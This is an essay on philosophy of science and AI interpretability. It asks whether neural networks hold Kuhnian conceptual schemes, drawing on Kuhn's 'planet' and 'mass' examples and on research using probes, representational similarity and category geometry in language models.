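# Whether a trained neural network has a conceptual scheme in Kuhn's sense

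## The question and the terms it needs

A conceptual scheme, as the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the phrase in his late work, is the system of kinds that a thinker must have before forming beliefs. Kuhn held that some scientific revolutions replace one scheme with another. One of his examples was the word "planet". Ptolemaic astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernican astronomers did the reverse. Kuhn argued in *The Road Since Structure* (1990) that the two groups differed in more than their beliefs about what orbits what. The Copernican sentence "planets travel around the sun" has no equivalent in the Ptolemaic vocabulary, because no kind in that vocabulary covers the bodies the sentence is about. Kuhn called this kind of failure incommensurability.

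Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also learn to group the things they process, without anyone specifying the groups. So two networks might differ as the two astronomies did. Both would use the word "planet" fluently, but one would group the Sun with Mars and Jupiter, while the other would group the Earth with them. It is not obvious what researchers would have to find inside the two networks to conclude that their schemes differ, rather than that one just has a few facts wrong.

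Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, each introduced the word "incommensurable" to the subject in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn recalled that both had borrowed it from mathematics after having trouble with old scientific texts, and that both denied that anyone could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of its rival. Kuhn used the word more broadly, though Feyerabend made more sweeping claims about it. In the decades after 1962, Kuhn narrowed the idea to differences in kinds, the version that a network could plausibly exemplify.

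Incommensurable things can still be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the term to Euclid, and its example is the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is longer by a factor of about 1.414, but no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Likewise, an observer can check two astronomies' predictions against where Mars appears next month, and prefer one of them, without translating either into the other. Researchers routinely compare two networks this way, by running both on the same data and measuring the errors.

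### Networks, layers and activation vectors

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error, changes every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. After "To be or not to", for example, a good model gives "be" a high probability. No step in this process specifies what a planet is, so any grouping of planets inside the network is a by-product of getting the predictions right.

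A layer with two units might receive a description of Mars as the numbers 1 and 2. If the first unit has the weights 3 and 0.5, its sum is 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. If the second has the weights −1 and 1, its sum is −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1. A common choice for the fixed function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer's output for Mars is (4, 1). This output is an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. In real networks, the list usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

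Now imagine two such networks, one trained on the writings of Ptolemy's followers and the other on those of Copernicus's, with these invented activation vectors:

| Input | Ptolemaic network | Copernican network |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Jupiter | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Sun | (4, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Earth | (0, 5) | (2, 4) |

Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between any two rows. Mars lies at distance 1 from the Sun and about 5.7 from the Earth in the Ptolemaic network, and these distances are swapped in the Copernican network. Later layers only weight and add again, so they tend to treat inputs that lie close together similarly, and closeness serves as a rough grouping. A network's representational geometry is the whole pattern of distances and directions among its activation vectors.

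The coordinates matter much less than the relative positions they give. Mars is (4, 1) in one network and (1, 4) in the other, but that could be only because the same two units are listed in the opposite order, and Mars and Jupiter are at distance 1 in both. The networks differ in where they place the Sun and the Earth relative to the rest. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn used a similar picture for people who share a vocabulary but learned it from different examples. Two maps of the United States can give Chicago different coordinates and still pick out the same city, provided both preserve the relative distances.

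Researchers make the comparison with a method called representational similarity analysis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as ranking pairs of inputs by how different their representations are in each network, then checking whether the rankings agree, so the result doesn't depend on either network's coordinates. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a variant to compare language models of three sizes, each before and after instruction tuning. For each of the six versions, the study took one vector for each of 171 emotions and tabulated the similarity of every pair. Agreement between the tables ranged from .9917 to .9964, where 1 means identical.

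Scores that high make it very unlikely that those models differ wholesale in how they arrange emotions. They are weaker evidence against a local difference, and Kuhn's incommensurability is local. The 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs, and each emotion appears in 170 of them. A network could therefore group one emotion with the wrong others and change little more than one per cent of the pairs.

### Features and probes

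A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input. On the usual assumption, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes out as an equation, a layer's activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a number for how strongly its property is present:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here x is the input, each φ is a direction and each f(x) is a strength. In the Ptolemaic network above, "first number up, second number down" works as a feature for being a planet. The first number minus the second is 3 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter, 2 for the Sun and −5 for the Earth.

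Researchers look for directions because single units are often hard to interpret: one unit may respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also list properties that networks arrange in other shapes, such as the days of the week, which some language models place on a circle. A network's concept does not need a human name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept if it stays identifiable across contexts, and they add that research has mostly kept to concepts people readily understand. This makes an alien scheme hard to find, since the kinds that would matter most are the ones nobody thinks to test for.

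The standard test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activation vectors. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and classifies the property as present if the total passes a cutoff. The subtraction above is a probe for Ptolemaic planets. A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on which property the researchers choose. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Researchers who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the network had no orderly representation of the board.

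Probes can also find categories that a network may not use. In the Ptolemaic network, again, four times the first number plus five times the second gives 21 for Mars, 25 for Jupiter, 25 for the Earth and 26 for the Sun. A cutoff at 25.5 separates the Sun from the other three, so a probe can extract the Copernican list of planets from a network whose geometry is Ptolemaic. The margin is thin here, but such a separation is much easier to find in a layer with hundreds of units and few examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as Millière and Buckner point out, it takes an intervention to show that the network relies on it. They cite an experiment in which erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its subject-verb agreement.

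### Scheme, beliefs and vocabulary

Two followers of Ptolemy might disagree about how far away Mars is. They would have different beliefs but the same conceptual scheme, because they sort heavenly bodies into the same kinds and disagree only about one member of one kind. Similarly, a network that puts the Martian year at 600 days has a fact wrong (the figure is about 687), and correcting it changes nothing else.

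A difference in vocabulary is neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in conceptual scheme. French and English astronomers use different words for the same kind, while the followers of Ptolemy and of Copernicus used the same word for different kinds. Kuhn's term "lexicon" means a structured vocabulary, the words together with their relations to one another, so it is much closer to a scheme than a word list is. A language model's vocabulary is only a fixed list of words and word fragments, called tokens. Two models can have the same list and still group things differently.

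### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim is that a trained network has a scheme at all. Kuhn did not think a scheme required language. In the 1990 lecture, he describes it as the working mode of a mental module which "at once supplies and bounds the set of beliefs it is possible to conceive", and says that animals have some such module. Kuhn was writing about living organisms, but a network's lack of speech or of a scientific community would not by itself rule out its having a scheme. The claim gains support if the same grouping appears in many tasks, if changing the grouping changes behaviour in all of them, and if the grouping limits what the network can easily learn next.

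The claim that a trained network has a conceptual scheme loses support if the network turns out to be a patchwork of separate rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits very well. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. The law that best fit those forces made no physical sense and changed with the subset of data. A network like that predicts well but has nothing unified enough to call a scheme, at least for gravity.

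It is unclear how far the result generalises. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with no built-in relation between neighbouring bins, so the network had to learn from examples which positions were close together, and did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and got much more orderly results.

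Liu and colleagues also found that probes recovered different quantities best from different networks, which bears on the claim that two networks can have different schemes. They trained the networks on the same simulated orbits but varied how many past positions each could use to predict the next one. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 when a probe recovers a quantity perfectly. With two past positions, probes recovered the gravitational force at about 0.999 and the dimensions of the orbital ellipse at only about 0.9. With a hundred past positions, they recovered the ellipse's dimensions at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian.

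This is evidence that training conditions can shift which quantities a network represents most cleanly. It is weaker evidence of two schemes, because a quantity that scores 0.9 is far from absent, and because forces and ellipse dimensions are quantities, whereas Kuhn's schemes consist of kinds. An older experiment has the same limitation. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) gave a network the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and made it store what it needed in two units. The units came to hold combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. This does not clearly make the network Copernican, because the researchers had simulated circular orbits and allowed the stored numbers to change only by a constant amount per week, and Sun-centred angles are the quantities that change that way. The network also never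 sorted anything into planets and non-planets.

Language models trained on old texts look more promising for finding differences in kinds. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model trained on old texts, with a 1913 cutoff. All of these models have cutoffs centuries after Copernicus, so "planet" is not a suitable test word. A difference between models in how they treat a word would count for little if it disappeared once their coordinates were matched up, or if two training runs on the same texts differed just as much.

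The strongest claim is that the difference between two networks blocks translation. Kuhn meant something strict by translation: a manual that says which string of words may replace which, with truth preserved every time. Learning the other language is a separate achievement. A historian can become fluent in Ptolemaic astronomy and still have no such manual, so the fact that people can come to understand a network's categories does not show that those categories translate into human ones. A fixed map that carried every distinction in one network over to the other, with no loss of truth, would refute the claim for that pair. The claim would gain support if every candidate map broke down at the same place, where the kinds of the two networks cut across each other and where Kuhn's no-overlap principle forbids simply adding the missing kind. (The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea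 of an untranslatable scheme makes sense in the first place.)

Liu and colleagues' two networks are far from meeting that test. Newton's theory yields Kepler's ellipses, and a short formula gives the force on a planet from its distance to the Sun, so a physicist can compute whatever one network represents cleanly from what the other represents.

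## Kuhn's account of a conceptual scheme and of incommensurability

As a graduate student in the 1940s, Kuhn thought parts of Aristotle's physics were nonsense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he traced the trouble to words such as "motion". A modern reader takes the word to mean change of place, but Aristotle's term also covered growth, decay and changes of quality. Once Kuhn read the text with the wider meaning, it made sense. He later drew from this the rule of thumb that if an able author seems to be writing nonsense, the reader has probably misunderstood a few connected terms.

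Kuhn's conclusions from such cases changed over the next decades. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey, 1993) distinguishes three periods. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn held that supporters of incommensurable theories differ in their concepts, their standards for good science and even what they see. Around 1970 he confined the idea to meaning and drew on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that many conflicting translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do. By 1983 he had settled on a failure of translation limited to a small group of interdefined terms.

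McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, replies that Kuhn's claim was local from the start. In the 1962 book, the followers of Newton and Einstein mean different things by "mass", yet they agree on what Mercury and a perihelion (the point of an orbit nearest the Sun) are. Kuhn also said he had intended a local claim, though Sankey finds this intention far from obvious in the original text. The disagreement is only about how to read that book, since nobody disputes that the papers of 1990 and 1991 make a local claim.

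### Kind terms and the no-overlap principle

Kuhn's late account concerns only what he calls kind terms, which stand for sorts of natural things, artefacts and social groupings. As a rough test, an English kind term can take "a" or "an", either alone or inside a phrase, as in "a dog" or "a gold ring". Kuhn thinks anyone who can use such a word properly also knows that it names a kind.

That knowledge matters because kinds obey the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" fit into one lexicon because every dog is a mammal, and "dog" and "cat" do because no dog is a cat. If people met an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw some boundaries between kinds, not just coin a new word. Kuhn mentions a more realistic case, the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young. Zoologists had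 no ready answer to whether it was a mammal, and deciding that it was would slightly change what it meant to be a mammal.

Such changes spread from one category to others. According to Kuhn, the main divisions between substances in the chemistry of 1750 were roughly those between solids, liquids and gases, and water was essentially liquid. In the 1780s chemists began to treat ice, water and steam as one substance in three states. They could not have made this change for water alone, because a chemistry that grouped water with ice but still treated liquids and solids as chemically different everywhere else would not have worked.

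### Why the two kinds of planet do not fit together

The followers of Ptolemy recognised seven planets and the followers of Copernicus six:

| Body | Ptolemaic kind | Copernican kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Mercury | planet | planet |
| Venus | planet | planet |
| Mars | planet | planet |
| Jupiter | planet | planet |
| Saturn | planet | planet |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |

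Five bodies are planets in both Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy. The Ptolemaic kind also includes the Sun and the Moon, and the Copernican kind also includes the Earth, so neither kind contains the other.

Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer tries to add the Copernican kind under a new name, say "circler". Mars would be both a planet and a circler, the Sun only a planet, and the Earth only a circler. The no-overlap principle forbids this partial overlap, which arises because Copernicus added the Earth. If he had only removed the Sun and the Moon from the list of planets, circlers would have been a sub-kind of planets, and the astronomer could have added the new word as easily as adding "poodle" to a lexicon that has "dog".

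A Ptolemaic astronomer can say "planets travel around the sun", but Ptolemaic astronomers count the Sun as a planet, so in their terms the sentence puts the Sun in orbit around itself. Kuhn therefore splits the evaluation of a statement into two steps. People must first settle whether the statement can be true or false at all, which depends on their lexicon. Only then can they ask whether the evidence entitles them to assert it.

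Names of individual bodies survive the revolution much better than names of kinds. In a passage from his posthumous book that McDowell quotes, Kuhn says that a historian can follow Venus or Saturn from one astronomy to the other, but cannot do the same for the kind "planet". Sankey points out that a translator may use a phrase where the other language has a single word, so a change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation. A translator might therefore replace "planet" with a list of the bodies it applies to.

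Listing the planets by name does not translate the Copernican sentence "Planets travel around the Sun". A Ptolemaic astronomer would understand "Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the Sun" and call it false, but the list omits the claim that the six bodies are of one kind, and it does not apply to a seventh. The Copernican sentence also covers Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781. Replacing "planet" with the description "body that travels around the Sun" fails too, because it turns the sentence into the triviality that whatever travels around the Sun travels around the Sun. So Kuhn's case is stronger than the mere lack of a matching word, although it requires every possible substitute for "planet" to fail.

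### Translation and language learning

Kuhn took a more everyday example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and a French speaker can choose a suitable one for any particular mat. But no single French statement is true in exactly the same situations as the English one. Joining the French words with "or" does not help, because *tapis* also covers carpets that an English speaker would not call mats. French speakers can still learn what English speakers mean by "mat".

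The example works only if translation means following a fixed manual, which may take context into account but leaves nothing to the translator's judgment. Professional translators, by contrast, often meet sentences that they can translate in several ways, all imperfect, and they decide each time what is most important to keep. Kuhn took the idea of the manual from Quine, who thought that endlessly many manuals would fit the speakers' behaviour, but Kuhn thought that often none would.

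The psychologist Susan Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, explains that a translator can replace each old term with a modern phrase that refers to the right thing and still hide why the original statements belong together. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley wrote of "dephlogisticated air", which a modern reader might render as "oxygen" in one place and "oxygen-enriched air" in another. Each phrase would refer to the right gas, but the translation would not show that Priestley used one expression because he thought dephlogisticated substances had something essential in common.

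Learning the old language avoids the problem of translating it. Kuhn accepts that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, come to understand anything said in another. He thinks philosophers have mistakenly inferred from this that anything said in one language can be translated into another. He also used this distinction between understanding and translation against Davidson's argument that the idea of rival conceptual schemes makes no sense. On Kuhn's view, Quine's imaginary field linguist, who works out an unknown language from scratch, is learning that language and may never be able to write a translation manual for it.

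Someone who learns the other scheme becomes bilingual. They have both concepts of planet but cannot merge them, because kind terms carry expectations. A Ptolemaic planet travels around the Earth and a Copernican one around the Sun, so an astronomer who applied both terms to Mars at once would expect it to do both. Kuhn wrote more generally in 1993, in a passage McDowell also quotes, that a thing in the region where two kinds overlap would fall under two incompatible natural laws.

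Bilinguals therefore have to remember which lexicon they are using. If they forget, they may say something to a Copernican that only a Ptolemaic listener would understand correctly. Historians add old terms to modern English, but Kuhn says they must keep these terms separate and use them only for special purposes. He compares the terms with "grue", a colour word that philosophers invented to discuss induction and that nobody seriously uses to describe emeralds. He admits that the parallel is imperfect, because the invented colour words can be translated into ordinary ones.

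### A module that comes before belief

Kuhn wrote about words because the sciences he studied record their knowledge in words and symbols. He thought concepts were closer to what he meant, so he said that a lexical taxonomy might better be called a conceptual scheme. He described a conceptual scheme as the operating mode of a mental module that must be in place before there can be any beliefs.

The Ptolemaic scheme allows both true beliefs and false ones, such as the belief that Mars is closer than the Moon. But Ptolemaic astronomers could not believe what Copernicus believed about planets until they learned a different set of kinds.

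Kuhn thought that animals also have this module and that it is older than language. He supposed that it evolved for the senses, chiefly vision, from an even more basic ability to recognise a thing as the same one by tracking its path through space and time. He gave no evidence for this in the lecture but promised reasons in a book. He had written six of the book's nine planned chapters when he died in 1996, and they appeared in 2022.

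It also does not matter how a thinker acquired the lexicon. Kuhn discusses teaching at length only because it gives clues to what people have once they possess a lexicon. In a note he says that nothing would change if a person inherited the lexicon genetically or a skilled neurosurgeon implanted it. Students learn kind terms from examples, however, and the surgeon would have to implant the memory traces that those examples leave.

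### Different features, same structure

Two people can share a lexicon without recognising things in the same way. Kuhn illustrates this with maps that give Chicago different coordinates, and he allows the sets of coordinates to have nothing in common. One birdwatcher might tell ducks from geese by neck and colouring, and another by call and gait. If their groupings agree, they can talk about ducks without trouble and may never discover that they rely on different features. In another note, Kuhn says that what a term refers to depends on the shared structure of the lexicon, not on the "feature spaces" in which individuals represent it.

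In the passage of the posthumous book that McDowell quotes, Kuhn describes this structure in more detail. A learner acquires a measure of similarity that groups the members of each kind into a cluster, with empty space between clusters, and also learns how the kinds lie relative to one another. Kuhn considered psychologists' prototype theory the closest to his own, but he thought it left out the relations between kinds, since it covers how far a bird is from a typical duck but not how far ducks are from geese.

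The map comparison leaves unclear how exact the agreement has to be. A good map preserves every relative distance. But two birdwatchers could sort all birds identically even though only one finds ducks and geese much alike. Kuhn evidently wants more than identical sorting, since the arrangement of the kinds is part of the structure, but matching every distance exactly seems too much to ask of any two people.

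### Two routes to "mass"

Students learn some of their kind terms by contrast, as they learn "liquid" along with "solid" and "gas". They learn others, such as "force", "mass" and "weight", together with the laws that connect them. Kuhn uses these Newtonian terms to show how people can agree in every ordinary case and still have learned different things.

Both of Kuhn's routes start with forces that students measure on a spring balance. On what might be called the inertia route, the teacher introduces mass through Newton's second law, F = ma, where F is the force on a body, m its mass and a its acceleration. If a force of 6 newtons accelerates a body at 2 metres per second squared, its mass is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 kilograms. Once students can measure mass, they find from observation that any two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses.

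On the gravity route, the teacher introduces mass through that law of attraction. If the spring balance reads 29.4 newtons for the body and 9.8 newtons for a standard kilogram in the same place, the body has a mass of 29.4 ÷ 9.8 = 3 kilograms. Students then apply known forces to bodies whose masses they have measured this way, record the accelerations and discover that F = ma.

Both groups get 3 kilograms and end up accepting the same two laws. They differ in which law they learned with the vocabulary and which they found by experiment, and Kuhn notes that this difference never comes up in ordinary scientific conversation.

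Now suppose astronomers observe the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth, moving in a way that Newton's theory does not predict. Scientists from the inertia route can suggest a different law of gravity, but their language commits them to F = ma. Those from the gravity route can suggest changing F = ma, but they must keep the law of gravity. The two groups had agreed about every measurement, but now they disagree about which law could be wrong.

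If neither repair works, someone will try to change both laws together. This cannot be done within the Newtonian lexicon, because "mass" gets its meaning only through these laws. Kuhn holds that a successful revision of this kind, such as Einstein's, creates a new lexicon, even if some of the new equations look like modified versions of Newton's.

Kuhn deliberately simplified this thought experiment. Real students usually learn a term like "mass" by a mixture of routes, which can include measuring mass from how fast a weight vibrates on a spring, so they can give up one route without losing the term. The example still shows that a test confined to familiar cases could miss a difference between two people's lexicons, because the difference is in what each would be prepared to revise.

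### Whether scientific kinds overlap after all

The no-overlap principle is the weakest part of the account as Kuhn stated it, because scientists routinely use overlapping kinds. *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (McDonough, 2003) shows this with the periodic table, which divides elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals and also arranges them in columns of chemical relatives. Nitrogen's column has nonmetals at the top and the metal bismuth further down, while most metals are in other columns. So "metal" and "member of nitrogen's column" share bismuth, but neither kind contains the other. The biological kinds "mammal", "carnivore" and "female" also overlap without any of them containing another. McDonough counts all of these as good scientific kinds because scientists use them to state important generalisations.

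McDonough separates two ideas that Kuhn had treated as one. The examples refute the first, that kinds within a single science never overlap. McDonough keeps the second, that the kinds of two rival sciences are incompatible when they cut across each other. The second idea seems to be enough for the planet case, since it makes no difference there whether either astronomy arranges its own kinds in a neat hierarchy.

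This preserves the conclusion that the two astronomies conflict, but it removes Kuhn's explanation of why translation fails. Kuhn held that the Ptolemaic astronomer could not adopt "circler" because the enlarged lexicon would have contained overlapping kinds. But chemists use overlapping kinds without difficulty, and astronomers could presumably do the same. McDonough is willing to loosen the tie between incommensurability and translation. Someone used to the card game Panguingue will make mistakes in Canasta that a beginner would not, such as collecting sequences that Canasta does not recognise. Old habits are enough to explain these mistakes, even if every rule can be translated.

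A better repair, based on Kuhn's remark about incompatible laws, could be to forbid overlap only between kinds whose laws conflict. The principle would then allow bismuth to be both a metal and a relative of nitrogen, since what chemists expect of each can be true of it. It would still forbid overlap between the two astronomies' kinds of planet, because their expectations cannot both be true of Mars. Kuhn's own history of water needs some such limit, since modern scientists use both "liquid" and "H2O" and have not had to give up either, even though the two overlap in liquid water.

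If, on the repaired account, two kinds clash only because of what people expect of their members, a difference of scheme begins to look like a difference of belief. Kuhn would have to reply that some laws are built into the vocabulary, as F = ma is for students who learn the term "mass" through inertia.

Mizrahi objects in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that a change in what a word refers to does not prove that two lexicons are incommensurable. For example, "kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, yet the two taxonomies are compatible. This is correct, but it does not count against Kuhn, because his case is different. The two kinds called "kid" have no members in common, so a dictionary can give the word two entries, whereas the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds called "planet" have five members in common.

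### Communities and individual minds

It is less clear whether a single thinker can have a scheme that differs from everyone else's. Kuhn attributes a lexicon primarily to a community, and he thinks it holds the members together and limits what they can discuss with outsiders. He compares the growth of new scientific specialties to the formation of biological species. Each specialty acquires a lexicon that differs in places from its neighbours', and no common language can express everything in even two of these lexicons. The group has the lexical structure as a population has a gene pool. Kuhn adds that nobody can fully understand how people sort things into kinds without considering the community that the sorting serves. A lone thinker who sorts things differently might therefore count only as someone who has not learned the language properly.

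But the same lecture also treats a lexicon as a module in one person's head. Members of a community have separate lexicons, united by their shared structure. So each individual has a lexicon to compare, whatever the community contributes.

Carey had used Kuhn's idea to compare individuals two years before the lecture. Her first piece of evidence is a conversation between a four-year-old boy and his mother, who asked him whether worms have baby worms. After a long pause he said no, worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small and helpless versions of bigger creatures, but worms can do so little that a small one is no more helpless than a large one. He said you could call short worms babies if you liked, but then you might as well speak of baby rocks.

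Carey acknowledges that the boy might only have had a false belief about worms. Her argument depends on how a group of concepts are related. Preschool children asked to name things that are not alive mention George Washington, monsters and pictures, but not tables. Carey's daughter, at three years and eight months, found it funny that you can see statues although they aren't alive, because her grandfather was dead and you couldn't see him. Carey concludes that these children have one notion where adults distinguish between dead, inanimate, absent and imaginary. Adults also group animals and plants together as living things, while preschool children treat plants as inactive natural objects, much like rocks. By about the age of ten, children have made the adult distinctions and grouped animals with plants. For Carey, incommensurability arises when two conceptual systems differ in both ways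 at once, so that each has concepts with no role in the other.

According to Carey, children can arrive at such a system even though they learn their words from adults, because they attach the words to concepts they already have. Their language depends partly on what they hear and partly on how they had grouped things before. Most conversations go smoothly because the children's and adults' systems largely agree. Dosher, the boy's mother, noticed the difference only because she happened to ask about worms.

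This only partly answers the objection about communities. No community of preschoolers taught the boy what a baby is, so an individual can evidently have kinds that the surrounding adults lack. But Carey describes a pattern that many children share at the same age, not one child's private scheme. She also concedes that she knows of no childhood counterpart to "phlogiston", a term with no adult equivalent. Her test is not quite Kuhn's, although it can lead to the same result. Young children often say that cats, the Sun and cars are alive. If they leave out trees, as Carey's account of plants suggests, then the child's category "alive" and the adult's both include cats, but neither category contains the other.

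## Whether a network's learned categories meet Kuhn's conditions

A grouping inside a network could be a kind in Kuhn's sense only if it contrasts with some groupings and contains or falls within others, limits what the network can represent, and carries expectations about its members. Researchers have run experiments that bear on all three conditions, usually for other purposes.

### Contrast with neighbouring kinds

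Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the groupings in more than 40 language models with those that people use. The human data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories and came from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people made judgments such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. For each model, Shani and colleagues took a vector for every item and ran k-means, a standard procedure that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each lies close to its cluster's mean. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one.

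The models scored about 0.45 on average with the vectors they look up for each word before processing context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size had little effect on the score. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

A score of 0.55 is far above chance and far from a perfect match, but it doesn't show whether the model's categories and the human ones overlap without either containing the other. The score falls if a model splits fruit into citrus and berries, although both groups lie inside "fruit" and Kuhn would see no obstacle to translation. It also falls if a model puts bats with robins and leaves penguins out, in which case the model's group and the human kind "bird" do overlap without either containing the other. The method also cannot show whether a model's own categories exclude one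 another, because k-means puts every item in exactly one cluster.

People also find robins more typical birds than penguins. Shani and colleagues looked for this in the models by comparing people's typicality ratings with how close the vector for a word such as "robin" lies to the vector for "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. They read this as a deep difference between models and people. Kuhn would probably have given this less weight, since he was more interested in the relations between kinds, which typicality scores do not measure.

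Shani and colleagues also report that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories. Their measure adds the number of bits a grouping preserves about its items to the average squared distance between items and the mean of their group. The models' clusters had lower totals, which are better, in every comparison. But part of this advantage comes from the method, because k-means chooses clusters to keep those squared distances small, and the people who sorted chairs and robins were not trying to do that.

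### Hierarchy

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues looked for hierarchy in the last step of a language model, where the model scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Each word has a vector, and the model computes the word's score by multiplying the entries of that vector by the matching entries of the vector for the text so far and adding up the products. They reasoned that a direction for "animal" should make all animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals.

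For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three words, with the vectors (2, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 2, 0) for "owl" and (0, 0, 2) for "rose", and an animal vector of (1, 1, 0). Adding the animal vector to the text's vector raises the scores of "dog" and "owl" by 2 each and leaves the score of "rose" unchanged. Each word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so the odds of "dog" against "rose" grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, while the odds of "dog" against "owl" stay the same. Those odds don't change because the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between "owl" and "dog": the dot product of (−2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) is −2 + 2 = 0.

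To test the idea, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, using 70% of the category's words. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, the nouns left out of the estimates lined up with their category's vector much as predicted, and random words did not. Adding a plant-to-animal direction typically multiplied the odds of animal words against plant words by about 170. On average it hardly changed the odds of mammal words against reptile words, although the odds for individual pairs of words often rose or fell by a factor of about three.

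The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they look, because nonsense categories can produce them too. In the three-word vocabulary, an invented category "glorp" that covers owls and roses would have the vector (0, 1, 1). The difference between "owl" and "glorp" is (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to (0, 1, 1), so "glorp" passes the test as well as "animal" does. When all the word vectors are perpendicular to one another, any hierarchy passes, so the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds of planet would both pass. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection in detail. It argues that the rescaling Park and colleagues apply first pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular, and that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The post reports the same geometry for nonsense categories and for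 random vectors that did not come from a trained model. It also reports that joy was perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect the two to point in opposite directions.

This objection is weaker against the result for held-out words. A nonsense category gives no basis for predicting which other words belong to it, and when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the prediction failed. So Gemma's vectors seem to contain many of WordNet's categories, regardless of the angles between them.

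Neural networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this tendency for simple networks whose layers only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Such a network separates plants from animals before it separates birds from fish.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain a related order in trained word vectors, where broad distinctions account for the largest differences. Their explanation starts from the tendency of words close together in WordNet to appear near each other in text. For organisms, they fit the strength of this tendency with 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words in the WordNet hierarchy. The fitted strength is 0.166 for "bird" and "fish",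 which are two steps apart through "animal", and 0.014 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

We can treat these figures as similarities among just four words, "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower", each with a similarity of 1.967 to itself. The contrast between the two animals and the two plants then has strength 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105, and the contrast between bird and fish has strength 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broad contrast is stronger whenever close relatives appear together more often than distant ones. Nava and Wyart found this order in Gemma and in word2vec, a much simpler method for making word vectors. Their formula also reproduced the near-perpendicular directions.

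Hierarchical geometry can therefore arise from the statistics of text, without any special mechanism for hierarchy. This origin is compatible with Kuhn's account, which does not require a thinker to acquire a lexicon in any particular way, but the network would also have to use the hierarchy.

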